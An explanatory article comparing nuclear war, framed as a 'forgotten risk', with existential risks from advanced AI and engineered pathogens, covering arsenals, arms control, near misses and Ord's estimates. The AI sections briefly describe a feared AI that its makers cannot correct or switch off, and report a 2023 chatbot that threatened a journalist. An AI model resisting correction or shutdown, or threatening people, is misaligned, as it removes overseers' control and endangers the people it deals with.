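# Nuclear war as a forgotten risk, and how it is compared with the risks of artificial intelligence

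## What it means to call nuclear war a forgotten risk

A nuclear war is a war in which at least one side uses nuclear weapons. This has happened once, in August 1945, when the United States destroyed the Japanese cities of Hiroshima and Nagasaki with one bomb each. The bombs and their immediate aftermath killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people, according to *Eighty years on from Hiroshima and Nagasaki, the world should not forget* (2025), a commentary from Chatham House, a London foreign-policy institute. Nine states now hold about 12,000 nuclear warheads in total, many far more powerful than those two bombs.

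Since the Cold War ended in 1991, many writers have complained that the public no longer thinks about nuclear war. More recently, some have added that attention has moved to artificial intelligence (AI) and other new technologies, and that perhaps it should not have. Whether any of this is true depends a good deal on what "forgotten" means.

### Four meanings of "forgotten"

A forgotten danger can be one that people do not worry about. Worry is a feeling, which pollsters measure by naming the danger and asking how much it troubles the respondent. A forgotten danger can also be one with low salience, meaning that it does not readily come to mind when nobody has named it. Pollsters measure salience by asking an open question, such as what the biggest problem facing the country is, and counting how many people answer "nuclear war". A third possibility is low perceived likelihood, which is a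 belief that the danger has little chance of occurring within, say, the next ten years. Finally, a danger can be neglected in practice, whatever people feel or believe about it, because few officials, researchers and funders work on reducing it.

Psychologists already make some of these distinctions. In *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, Kause, Fischer and colleagues (2026) mapped research since the Cold War and sorted people's responses into beliefs (including the perceived likelihood of nuclear war), feelings such as worry and sadness, actions such as writing to an elected representative, and knowledge. The list omits salience, though much of the complaint that nuclear war is forgotten is about salience. Knowledge is a separate matter, since a person can be frightened of nuclear warheads without knowing how many exist.

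People can be very worried about a risk that has little salience for them. In an invented example, a pollster asks a nurse to name the country's most serious problems, and she names rents, hospital waiting times and crime. The pollster then asks how worried she is about a nuclear war, and she answers "very". Both answers are honest, but she had not been thinking about nuclear war until the pollster mentioned it. Nuclear war therefore gets the highest possible score for worry and none for salience. A newspaper could truthfully report the interview as showing either that people fear nuclear war or that nobody thinks about it any more. The nurse might well put the probability of nuclear war at one in a hundred and still be very worried, because worry depends on how bad an outcome would be as well as on how likely it is.

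The Chatham House commentary shifts from one meaning to another. It first claims, without citing a survey, that awareness of nuclear dangers in the general population has fallen significantly since the Cold War. A few lines later, the claim is about how present the risk is in "the public imagination", which is salience. The same passage lists a film (*Oppenheimer*), a series of computer games (*Fallout*) and a book (*Nuclear War: A Scenario*) that have all recently reached large audiences. The claim may still be correct, but a poll on worry could neither confirm nor refute it.

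Governments still pay attention to nuclear weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states kept modernizing their arsenals in 2025, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the annual summary from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). But governments may have neglected the work of making nuclear war less likely or less deadly, and a large weapons budget is not evidence of that work.

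### How attention has risen and fallen

Public attention to nuclear weapons has come in waves, most of them set off by events that people could see or feel. After Hiroshima, people widely dreaded the bomb, though only the United States had it until the Soviet Union tested its own in 1949. In the 1950s, the danger reached ordinary households even without a war, because open-air tests threw up radioactive dust, known as fallout, that the wind carried for thousands of kilometres. An American hydrogen-bomb test in the Pacific in March 1954 sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and parents in many countries began to worry about radioactive strontium in their children's milk.

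The Cuban missile crisis began in October 1962, when the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. For thirteen days the two governments were closer to war than at any other time in the Cold War. The following year they agreed with Britain to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. Tests continued underground, where they produced little fallout, and much of the protest faded even though the arsenals kept growing.

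The next wave of public concern came in the early 1980s. The two powers were stationing new missiles in Europe, and in the United States the freeze movement demanded that both sides stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. About a million people marched in New York in June 1982. That same year, according to Kause and colleagues, members of the American Psychological Association backed a resolution for an immediate halt to the arms race. Television films about nuclear war, *The Day After* in the United States and *Threads* in Britain, reached huge audiences. President Reagan wrote in his diary that *The Day After* had left a lasting impression on him. Chatham House credits the film with making him much more willing to negotiate, though the diary is weak evidence for that claim.

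Negotiations followed, whether or not the film contributed to them. In Geneva in November 1985, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev declared that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*, an article about the phrase in the Indian newspaper Mint, connects that meeting to the INF Treaty of 1987, which abolished a whole category of missiles, and to START I in 1991, which required large cuts in long-range weapons.

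Kause and colleagues write that the perceived risk from nuclear weapons stayed lower in the decades after 1991 and rose substantially again after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. They cite the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine that publishes expert judgements of the danger, so it is weaker evidence about what the public felt.

Arms control treaties also began to break down while nuclear war was getting little attention. The United States announced in 2001 that it was leaving the treaty that limited missile defences, and by 2020 it had also left the INF Treaty, after accusing Russia of building missiles that violated it. In 2021 evidence emerged that China was enlarging its arsenal. But 122 states without nuclear weapons were still concerned enough to agree in 2017 on a treaty prohibiting such weapons, which entered into force in 2021 without any nuclear-armed state.

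In 2022 Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons in its war on Ukraine. In August of that year, António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, warned of a nuclear danger not seen since the height of the Cold War. In 2024 *The New York Times* began a series on the subject, and the UN General Assembly voted by a large majority for a study of the effects of nuclear war, the UN's first since the 1980s. Anyone who now calls the risk forgotten must therefore mean either the three decades before 2022 or something that has not changed despite the alarm since then.

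### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

The world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to about 12,300 in 2025 and roughly 12,187 at the start of 2026. The great majority of the reduction happened in the 1990s, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a count that the Federation of American Scientists keeps up to date. The stock is still shrinking only because Russia and the United States are dismantling warheads they had already retired.

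The number of nuclear warheads that armed forces could use rose to about 9,745 in January 2026, some 130 more than a year earlier, according to Kristensen and Korda (2026) in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter in SIPRI's yearbook. Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) reports that 2025 was the ninth year of increase in a row. About 4,012 of the usable warheads are on missiles or at bomber bases, and between 2,100 and 2,200 of those are on high alert, ready for launch at short notice. SIPRI expects the total number of warheads to start rising soon too.

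| State | Usable warheads | Total, with retired warheads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 225 | 225 |
| India | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 60 | 60 |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 |

Kristensen and colleagues estimated these figures for the beginning of 2026, and some are much firmer than others. The US figure builds on numbers its government has declassified, while Israel does not acknowledge having the weapons. The uncertainty is growing because Britain stopped publishing figures for its arsenal in 2021 and France announced in 2026 that it would do the same.

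New START, a treaty signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia, which have the two largest nuclear arsenals, to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026, leaving both countries without a binding limit for the first time in more than half a century, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The treaty had already weakened. On-site inspections stopped in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never resumed. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation and stopped sending the data the treaty required, though both governments said they still kept to the numerical limits.

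President Putin offered to observe those limits for another year if Washington did the same, but President Trump did not take up the offer. According to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections*, his administration argues that a treaty with Russia alone makes no sense while China builds weapons without restriction and Russia's short-range weapons go uncounted. Russia answers that Britain and France would then have to join too. In February both governments agreed that talks were urgent, but at the end of September the Kremlin's spokesman complained that they should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

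On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and China's president, Xi Jinping, met in Shenzhen and repeated the Reagan-Gorbachev sentence. They also promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the full text published by Xinhua, covers the nuclear pledge in two sentences. The pledge is the last of four points, after reform of the UN, supplies of refined petroleum and the legal immunity of state officials. The leaders set no timetable for the dialogue and did not commit to any cuts, as Mint noted.

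With the limits gone, Russia and the United States can both add warheads to their existing missiles, and SIPRI thinks both are likely to deploy more in the years ahead. Outsiders have already lost the declarations that the treaty required, which they used to check their estimates. The wider arms control system is weak as well. In May 2026, a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the 1968 agreement meant to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, ended without an agreed final document for the third time in a row.

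China accounts for the biggest change in nuclear arsenals. The US Defense Department put China's stockpile in the low 200s in 2020 and in the low 600s by 2024, and expects it to exceed 1,000 warheads by 2030. But growth has slowed. El Cronista's *China could top 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030* reports that forecast alongside SIPRI's estimate that China added about 20 warheads in 2025. To get from 620 to 1,000 by 2030, China would have to build 75 to 95 a year. It has added launchers faster, and SIPRI estimates that it already has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either Russia or the United States.

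Many in Washington see China's nuclear build-up as a rapid push for parity. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, uses Chinese sources to argue that since the 1960s the size of the force has depended on who China's leaders think their main adversary is, and that they are now applying the same strategy to a new adversary. The two readings imply different eventual sizes for the force, and we cannot yet tell from the number of warheads which is right. Even 1,000 warheads would be only about a quarter of the present Russian or American stockpile.

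### Catastrophic, extinction and existential risk

Comparisons between nuclear war and AI use three similar-sounding terms, one of which is catastrophic risk, the chance of an event that kills a large number of people worldwide. Some studies count any event that kills more than 10 million people, while others count only those that kill at least 10% of humanity, which today means more than 800 million people. A nuclear war that killed 50 million would be a catastrophe only by the lower threshold. The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki together fall far below both. Readers therefore need to know which threshold a study uses to interpret its probability of "nuclear catastrophe".

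Extinction risk is the chance that every human being dies. Existential risk includes extinction and any other permanent loss of humanity's long-term prospects, such as a collapse from which the survivors never rebuild or a worldwide tyranny that nobody can overthrow. In ordinary speech, "existential threat" means a very grave threat, and Kause and colleagues apply the phrase to nuclear weapons without arguing that these could end humanity. Under the strict definition, they would need to show this. Much of the argument over whether nuclear war could be an existential risk depends on nuclear winter, the global cooling and crop failure that smoke from burning cities might cause.

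"Emerging technological risks" are dangers from technologies still under development, here mainly advanced AI and engineered pathogens, which are germs altered to spread more easily or kill more often. The comparisons with nuclear war concern AI systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work, not AI's other harms, such as biased hiring software and faked images. One fear is that such a system will pursue aims its makers never intended, and that they will be unable to correct it or switch it off. People might then permanently lose control of their future, or die. Governments, groups or individuals might also deliberately use such a system to design a pathogen or seize power.

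AI could help start a nuclear war, for example by giving a false warning of attack. Kristensen and Korda report that AI already contributes to many of the systems that states use to oversee and command their nuclear forces, probably mostly in maintenance, training and routine monitoring. Deaths in a war set off by AI would fall under both AI risk and nuclear risk, so adding estimates of the two could count the same deaths twice.

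## The view that nuclear danger has been wrongly forgotten

Ernest Moniz was responsible for the US nuclear stockpile as energy secretary from 2013 to 2017. By 2020 he was running the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that works to reduce nuclear and biological dangers. That year he wrote in NBC News' *The risk of a nuclear attack is back at historic levels* that the risk of someone using a nuclear weapon was higher than at any time since the Cuban missile crisis. In Truthout's *Threat of Nuclear War Is Rising* (2025), Laura Grego, a senior scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says that public awareness of nuclear risks has fallen to new lows.

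Both could be right without anyone having made a mistake. People might reasonably ignore a danger that they cannot affect, or one that eighty years of experience has shown to be small. To conclude that the public has *wrongly* forgotten nuclear war, its critics need four premises:

1. The danger of nuclear war has grown since the end of the Cold War.
2. Public attention to it has shrunk.
3. Leaders are more careful with nuclear weapons when the public is paying attention.
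4. Decades without nuclear use are weak evidence of safety.

Moniz and Grego argue mainly for the first three. Benoît Pelopidas, a political scientist at Sciences Po in Paris, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, defend the fourth most fully. Cowen's argument hardly depends on the danger having grown. In *Why a nuclear war is still very possible*, published in Gulf News, he calls the risk in any single year quite small but still ranks nuclear war as the world's biggest problem, because the risk accumulates over the years.

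### More danger, less attention

Moniz had raised his estimate by 2024, when he told Physics Today's *Q&A* (2024) that the risk was "probably at least on the scale of the Cuban missile crisis". He cited Russia's threats over Ukraine, North Korea's weapons and the possibility of cyberattacks. He also argued that the old treaties relied on Washington and Moscow having equal numbers of weapons, which stops working once China has a force of similar size. He predicted that American hawks will want as many warheads as Russia and China combined, which neither country would accept, leading to an arms race.

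Other former officials had reached similar conclusions earlier. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, said in 2014 that he feared a new nuclear arms race had already begun, according to The Nation (2026).

Writers who share this view often cite the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* sets each year to show how close its experts think the world is to catastrophe. Carnegie Corporation of New York, which funds the *Bulletin*, notes that the clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight in 1991 and at 85 seconds in 2026. But the clock now also covers climate change, biological threats and AI, so it is unclear how much of the movement is due to nuclear weapons. Both the clock and Moniz's comparison with 1962 are judgments rather than measurements. The changes Moniz lists are real, however, and most have no counterpart in the 1990s.

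Grego's evidence that attention has shrunk comes from members of Congress, who tell her that their constituents almost never bring up nuclear weapons. Legislators told Moniz's organization the same thing. These reports are good evidence that politicians feel little pressure, but a poor guide to how people feel, since those who are frightened but think nothing can be done have no reason to write to their representatives.

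*Nuclear Complacency* (2025), Carnegie Council and the Harry Frank Guggenheim Foundation's summary of a one-day expert workshop held that April, reports that one participant cited a study in which a large majority of Americans cared about nuclear weapons. But the participant thought Americans had no sense that they could do anything about the weapons. In an interview with the podcast Vis a Vis (2022), Pelopidas said that most French respondents to his survey had also come to feel powerless and had disengaged. The claim that the public has forgotten nuclear war is therefore more plausible if it refers to low salience and missing political pressure than if it refers to a lack of worry.

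### Why people might forget

One proposed reason people have forgotten nuclear danger is psychic numbing, in which feeling weakens as the number of possible victims grows. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton coined the phrase for rescue workers in Hiroshima, who had to stop feeling to keep working. The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the idea to explain why people far from a disaster feel so little when they read about mass deaths.

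Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked volunteers to imagine awarding research grants and to say how many lives a medical institute would need to save to deserve $10 million. The median answer was 9,000 when a disease threatened 15,000 people, and 100,000 when it threatened 290,000. The volunteers required about eleven times as many lives saved for the same money, as though each life were worth less when more people were at risk.

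Related experiments on charity have held up less well. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found that people gave more to a named seven-year-old girl in Mali than to an appeal based on statistics about millions of hungry people. Other researchers repeated the experiment in 2024 and found no such effect. *The elusive power of the individual victim* likewise reports no difference between appeals for one victim and for many. These results concern sympathy for a single named person, so they do not directly undermine the grant experiment.

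The charity experiments concern strangers, but a nuclear war would also threaten the respondents themselves. *The Risks We Dread*, a set of experiments on threats to people's own communities, suggests that people fear a risk that would kill a hundred people more than one that would kill ten, but that fear then levels off. If it stays level at much higher death tolls, people may dread a nuclear war no more than a much smaller disaster. But numbing of any kind does not explain well why attention has declined, because the possible death toll was at least as large in 1982, when a million people marched in New York against nuclear weapons.

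The deaths of people who remember the danger would better explain a decline in concern. Moniz recalls that the journalist John Hersey revisited survivors of Hiroshima four decades after the bombing and wrote of one of them, Kiyoshi Tanimoto, "His memory, like the world's, was getting spotty." Pelopidas (2017), in *The unbearable lightness of luck*, worries more about what leaders remember. He noted that the last senior official who had lived through the Cuban missile crisis had died, and that leaders who know such crises only from books may be overconfident that they could manage one.

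The public never knew some of what it is supposed to have forgotten. Even people who lived through the Cuban missile crisis often missed how serious it was. Pelopidas found that the French were surprisingly unafraid in October 1962. They were preoccupied with a referendum on President de Gaulle's future and the trial of a man who had tried to kill him, and many saw the crisis as a regional affair. Scholars then took about three decades to grasp how dangerous it had been.

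Nuclear weapons have also become less visible. No country has exploded one in the open air since 1980, which Pelopidas gives as one reason the danger feels remote. He adds that government experts could not admit to the arsenal's weaknesses even if they knew of them, because part of their job is to convince potential enemies that it works. He also blames films made after the Cold War, which often treat nuclear weapons as relics or as a way to save the Earth from an asteroid. This criticism fits films released since 2022 less well. *Oppenheimer* won seven Academy Awards, and Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite*, released in 2025, is about a missile heading for the United States.

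The belief that nuclear war belongs to a past age appears most clearly in *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (Fond, Volmert and colleagues, 2016). The FrameWorks Institute, an American research group, carried out the study for Ploughshares, a foundation that funds work against nuclear weapons. Researchers interviewed 20 "influencers", leaders in technology, entertainment, business and communications, for 90 minutes each. They also stopped 32 people on the streets of Brooklyn and Chicago for shorter conversations.

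Many of the influencers assumed that the nuclear threat had ended with the Cold War, apart from "rogue" states and terrorists, and several considered disarmament an old-fashioned cause. One, asked to rank the issue against four others on a scale of one to five, put it at 20. Another said it could be left alone because it was "already trending the right way". Participants in the 2025 workshop thought that the large number of agreements signed after the Cold War had led many people to regard the nuclear question as solved.

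We cannot tell how common these beliefs were from interviews with 52 people, only five of whom called themselves conservative. The interviews also took place six years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But they do cast doubt on the popular view, shared by Grego, that people do not know how terrible a nuclear war would be. The interviewees readily described destroyed cities and lingering radiation, and Fond and colleagues concluded that they were aware of the danger but lacked interest and did not feel able to help.

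### Near misses and the argument from luck

Moniz attributes the absence of nuclear war since 1945 to "a remarkable mix of diligence and diplomacy, grace and good luck". If luck played a large part, that absence is weaker evidence of future safety than it seems.

Pelopidas has tried to define luck precisely. He counts avoiding an unwanted nuclear explosion as luck if it happened because a safeguard failed (someone disobeyed an order, for example), despite a safeguard's failure, or because of something outside anyone's control. His example of the last is a fire at Grand Forks Air Force Base in North Dakota in September 1980. An engine of a B-52 bomber carrying nuclear missiles caught fire and burned for more than three hours while firefighters failed to put it out. The fire did not reach the weapons because a strong wind happened to be blowing the flames away from them.

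The best-known false alarm came three years later. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to assess the warning. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. The satellites had in fact detected sunlight reflected from clouds.

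Weiner (2023) contrasts two readings of such events. In the first, deterrence "fails safe", meaning that cool heads and technical safeguards prevail when something goes wrong, and the rare problems are tolerable. In the second, the good outcomes were coincidences. The outcome of the Grand Forks fire is hard to attribute to anything except luck, but the fire threatened an accident on American soil rather than a nuclear war. The false alarm could have contributed to a war, but Petrov was there so that a human would assess the warning, and defenders of the system can count him as a safeguard that worked. Pelopidas would ask whether another officer would have made the same judgement.

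We can calculate how much the absence of nuclear use since 1945 reveals about the risk. If the chance of nuclear use is the same each year, *p*, then the chance of *n* years without any is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The table applies this formula to the 81 years since 1945 and to the next century. The yearly risks are illustrations, not estimates.

| Yearly risk of nuclear use | Chance of 81 years without it | Chance of at least one use in the next 100 years |
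| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 5% | 2% | 99% |

Eighty years without nuclear use are strong evidence against a constant yearly risk of 5%, but they do little to distinguish a risk of 0.1% from one of 1%. Such a record is only about twice as likely at 0.1% as at 1%, while the chance of nuclear use in the next century is more than six times as high at 1% as at 0.1%.

The crises we survived set a similar limit. The host of Vis a Vis counted at least 15 close calls since the 1950s. If each had carried a 50% chance of leading to war, the chance of surviving all 15 would have been one in 32,768, so the typical close call must have been much less dangerous than that. But if each had carried a 10% chance, we would still have had about a one in five chance of surviving them all.

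Historians do not have a full list of close calls. Their evidence comes mainly from American and British archives and interviews, with some French material, and other nuclear states have released much less. They also do not study a random sample of possible histories. Pelopidas (2020) writes of a "survivability bias" in the scholarship in *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)*. If a crisis had led to an all-out war, there might be few historians left to study it. The bias is weaker for smaller disasters, because a single exploded warhead would have left plenty of witnesses.

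Cowen compares nuclear risk to selling a deeply out-of-the-money put option. The seller collects a small fee and promises to buy shares at a fixed price well below today's. Nearly always, the price stays above that level and the seller keeps the fee. But after a crash, the seller must buy nearly worthless shares at the agreed price and can lose everything, so a long run of fees does not show that the promise was safe.

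The comparison is good, but Cowen draws too strong a conclusion from it. He argues, against the psychologist Steven Pinker, that a nuclear war is likely sooner or later "no matter how positive the general trends". That follows only if the yearly risk stays above some minimum. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every ten years, the chance that a nuclear war ever happens is about 18%. So the trends matter, and the argument from luck is most worrying for someone who already believes that the danger has stopped falling.

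### What the freeze movement achieved

The claim that public attention makes leaders more careful rests largely on history. In Truthout's *Scientists say public engagement and pressure are key to reducing nuclear risks*, Alexandra Bell, head of the *Bulletin*, says "We've done this before," and the article credits sustained movements and public pressure with the 1963 test ban and the superpowers' nuclear arms reductions in the 1980s.

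The test ban is the easier case, but it gave the public relief from fallout and very little else.

The freeze movement of the early 1980s failed in its aim of halting the arms race. In 1982, voters approved the freeze in most of the states that held a referendum on it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution in favour in May 1983, but the Senate rejected the idea. The United States began stationing new missiles in Europe that November, and a year later Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 of the 50 states.

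Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, credits popular pressure with pushing Reagan from confrontation towards negotiation. Other historians give more weight to Gorbachev, or to an American military build-up that the Soviet economy could not match. Reagan adopted a more conciliatory public tone in January 1984, fourteen months before Gorbachev took office, so Gorbachev's leadership cannot explain that first step.

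By January 1984, Reagan had several reasons to change his tone. He faced an election in which his opponents would call him reckless, partly because of the antinuclear movement. He had also watched *The Day After* and learned that Soviet leaders seemed to fear an American attack. It is unclear from the historical record how much each of these influenced him. The treaties came only after Gorbachev took power. The movement probably made negotiation more attractive to American politicians, but there is no good reason to think it could have produced the treaties without a willing partner in Moscow.

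Later events further weaken the link between public attention and caution. Most of the reduction in warheads came in the 1990s, after the marches had ended. In 1991 President George H. W. Bush withdrew American short-range nuclear weapons from South Korea, and most of those in Europe, without waiting for a treaty and without pressure from a mass movement. Friendly relations with Moscow seem to have done more for disarmament than public alarm did.

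Alarm can also push leaders to build more weapons. In the 1960 presidential campaign, John F. Kennedy attacked the government over a supposed "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. The gap did not exist, but fear of it helped build support for more American missiles. When Physics Today asked Moniz whether greater awareness might strengthen support for an arms build-up today, he replied that his side would have to "guide education in our way". In other words, he accepts that the effect of greater awareness depends on what people conclude from it.

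### Replies to the argument

Critics can say that people stopped thinking about nuclear war because the danger had shrunk. The Soviet Union collapsed, and by Moniz's own figure American and Russian arsenals have shrunk by 85% since the mid-1980s. One of the influencers interviewed in 2016 made this argument, saying that Russia had far fewer weapons than before and that the two powers no longer needed to fight.

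The critics are right about the decades when attention to nuclear war fell. Someone who worried less about it in 1995 than in 1983 was responding sensibly to events. But that does not justify leaving attention low now. Smaller arsenals mainly reduce the number of people a war would kill, while better relations reduce the chance that one will start. Relations have deteriorated badly since the 1990s, and the remaining weapons still have the combined explosive power of about 146,600 Hiroshima bombs, according to Truthout.

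Others reply that deterrence has worked. Nuclear-armed states have avoided all-out war with each other since 1945, perhaps because their leaders understand how destructive it would be. On this view, public calm is a sign of success. Pacific Forum, a foreign-policy institute in Honolulu, agrees that deterrence and arms control have succeeded but concludes that their success may be making people complacent.

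Pelopidas disputes the assumption behind deterrence that nuclear threats frighten leaders into caution. When the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, learned from his advisers during the Cuban missile crisis that Berlin was defenceless, he urged the Americans to escalate. One such case does not refute deterrence, and Adenauer did not control any nuclear weapons. Kennedy and the Soviet premier Nikita Khrushchev, who did, both drew back. Still, deterrence does not prevent accidents such as a fire on a bomber, and we cannot tell from the record whether it has reduced the yearly risk to 0.1% or only to 1%.

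A different reply is that the danger is serious but alarm may not help. Pelopidas says people commonly reason that either a nuclear war will kill them anyway, or there will be no war and they will be happier ignoring the danger. Participants in the 2025 workshop compared nuclear weapons to a meteor, which feels pointless to worry about because nobody can escape it. Fond and colleagues warn that messages about danger alone may overwhelm people, and they advise campaigners to talk about solutions. They had not tested this, and they list whether such messages backfire among the questions for later experiments.

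The early 1980s are a partial counterexample, since people were very frightened then and they marched. But the freeze movement gave them a simple demand that both governments could in principle have met the next day. A campaign today would have to persuade three large nuclear powers instead of two, and it does not yet have a demand as simple.

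## The view that new technologies now pose the greater threat

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He believed that the difference between the second and third was "very much greater" than the difference between the first and second, though he expected most people to think the opposite.

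Parfit's reason was the length of the future. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilization began only a few thousand years ago. He compared the possible history of civilization to a day, of which only a fraction of a second has passed. One per cent of today's population is about 80 million people, whose descendants could rebuild. If nobody survives, all later generations are lost too.

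On this measure, the number of deaths matters much less than whether humanity has a future afterwards. Someone can therefore accept everything Moniz and Grego say about the growing danger of nuclear war and still rank it below AI. They need to believe that losing humanity's future is far worse than losing most of the people now alive, and that AI is more likely than nuclear war to end that future.

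### From nuclear extinction to existential risk

Parfit thought that people could already destroy mankind, and he gave nuclear war as his example without comparing it with other technologies. *A simple argument for the badness of human extinction* quotes similar reasoning about nuclear winter from the astronomer Carl Sagan and the atmospheric scientist Richard Turco. They estimated that if humanity otherwise lasted another 10 million years, about a quadrillion (a million billion) people would live in total. A nuclear winter that caused extinction would then be roughly a million times worse than the direct effects of the war.

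Counting future generations made nuclear war look more important in the 1980s. It now tends to have the opposite effect, because several of the people who accept this reasoning doubt that a nuclear war would kill everyone.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom extended the argument from extinction to existential risk in his 2002 paper, *Existential Risks*. He thought an all-out war between the United States and the Soviet Union might have been an existential risk, but a nuclear war between India and Pakistan would not be, because humanity could recover from it. He was more worried about technologies that nobody had yet built, including machines far more intelligent than people. He argued that humanity could not learn to manage such dangers by trial and error because it might not survive the first error. According to a database of published estimates by Aird (2020), Bostrom put the chance of an existential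 disaster at 25% or more, without specifying a date.

### Ord's estimates

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord compared the dangers numerically in *The Precipice* (2020). His estimates cover existential catastrophe over the following hundred years, including a permanent collapse of civilization as well as extinction.

| Cause of existential catastrophe | Ord's estimate for the next 100 years |
| --- | --- |
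| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 |
| Natural pandemics | 1 in 10,000 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| All causes, including some not shown | 1 in 6 |

"Unaligned" AI has aims that conflict with what people want. Ord began his estimate of 1 in 10 with what he took to be the overall view of experts, that there is about a 1 in 2 chance that within the century someone will develop AI agents that outperform humans at almost every task. His estimate therefore implies that such agents, if developed, have about a 1 in 5 chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Experts' forecasts give some support to the 1 in 2 figure. The 1 in 5 figure is largely Ord's own judgement of how hard it will be to give the agents suitable aims, and of what will happen if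 we fail.

His low figure for nuclear war does not mean he thinks such a war is unlikely. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord said he knew of no scientific pathway by which an all-out war with current arsenals would lead to extinction, and no solid account of how it could permanently end civilization. In the book, he pointed to New Zealand and south-east Australia. Both are unlikely targets, and the surrounding ocean would protect them from the worst of a nuclear winter. He found it hard to see why they would not survive with most of their technology and institutions. *Why I'm less optimistic than Toby Ord about New Zealand* agrees that the country is an unlikely target but is gloomier about its prospects.

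The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in its *Nuclear weapons problem profile*, puts the chance of a nuclear war in the next 100 years at roughly 20–50%. Combined with Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000, this implies that only one nuclear war in every 200 to 500 would permanently ruin humanity's prospects.

Ord asked readers not to treat his numbers as objective or precise. He meant them to show "the right order of magnitude" and thought that each could easily be three times too high or too low. Even if the AI figure were three times too high and the nuclear figure three times too low, AI would still be about eleven times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. But *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* warns that readers may anchor on his figures, relying on the first numbers they see even if they have good reason to doubt them.

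Ord gave no new estimates in his 2024 talk. He said none of the old ones had changed much, but nuclear risk had risen, while changes in AI and pandemics had not clearly raised or lowered the risks they posed. When he was writing the book, nuclear war had seemed to him "a forgotten menace", but he said Russia's invasion of Ukraine had since brought nuclear powers closer to war than anyone expected then. He also thought arsenals would most likely grow. That would weaken his case for the low nuclear estimate, which rested partly on the size of the arsenals when he wrote.

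### Why AI and pathogens might be harder to control

Governments have been handling nuclear weapons for eighty years, while nobody has a comparable record of controlling AI systems more capable than the people in charge of them. That makes the outcome with AI uncertain, but it isn't a reason to expect disaster. Pelopidas would add that the nuclear record itself owes something to luck.

AI developers have also gained one advantage since Ord began his book. The leading systems at that time learned to beat opponents at games and had no information about human values. Language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, much of it about how people treat each other. Ord thinks developers can now give AI systems enough information about ethics, and that the difficulty is "making them care".

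Competition between private companies is another reason for concern. Nine governments control all the world's nuclear warheads, while companies that compete for customers build most of the leading AI systems. Ord writes that AI laboratories, once cautious and fairly academic, came to depend for computing power on large corporations that want products quickly. In 2023, Microsoft tried to challenge Google's search business with a chatbot that threatened a journalist who had written about it unfavourably. Ord thinks the chatbot was only imitating a character who wanted revenge. He worries more that companies racing each other will release risky systems, resist regulation and find it hard to stop if their systems become too dangerous.

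The need for so much computing power also limits who can join the race and gives governments something to control. In October 2022, for example, the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Engineered pathogens may be harder to control this way, because people with less skill and simpler laboratories can increasingly reproduce the latest techniques. Ord notes that very few people want to cause a catastrophic pandemic, but the chance that one of them can do it grows with the number of people who have the means. If one person in ten million were willing, a group of 1,000 capable people would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of including such a person, and a group of a million would have about a 1 in 10 chance.

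AI could help more people learn how to make pathogens. It is also speeding up biological research. Biologists had worked out the structures of about 50,000 proteins when Ord wrote his book. DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold has since predicted about 200 million. Nuclear weapons change much more slowly, so governments have more time to adapt their rules to them.

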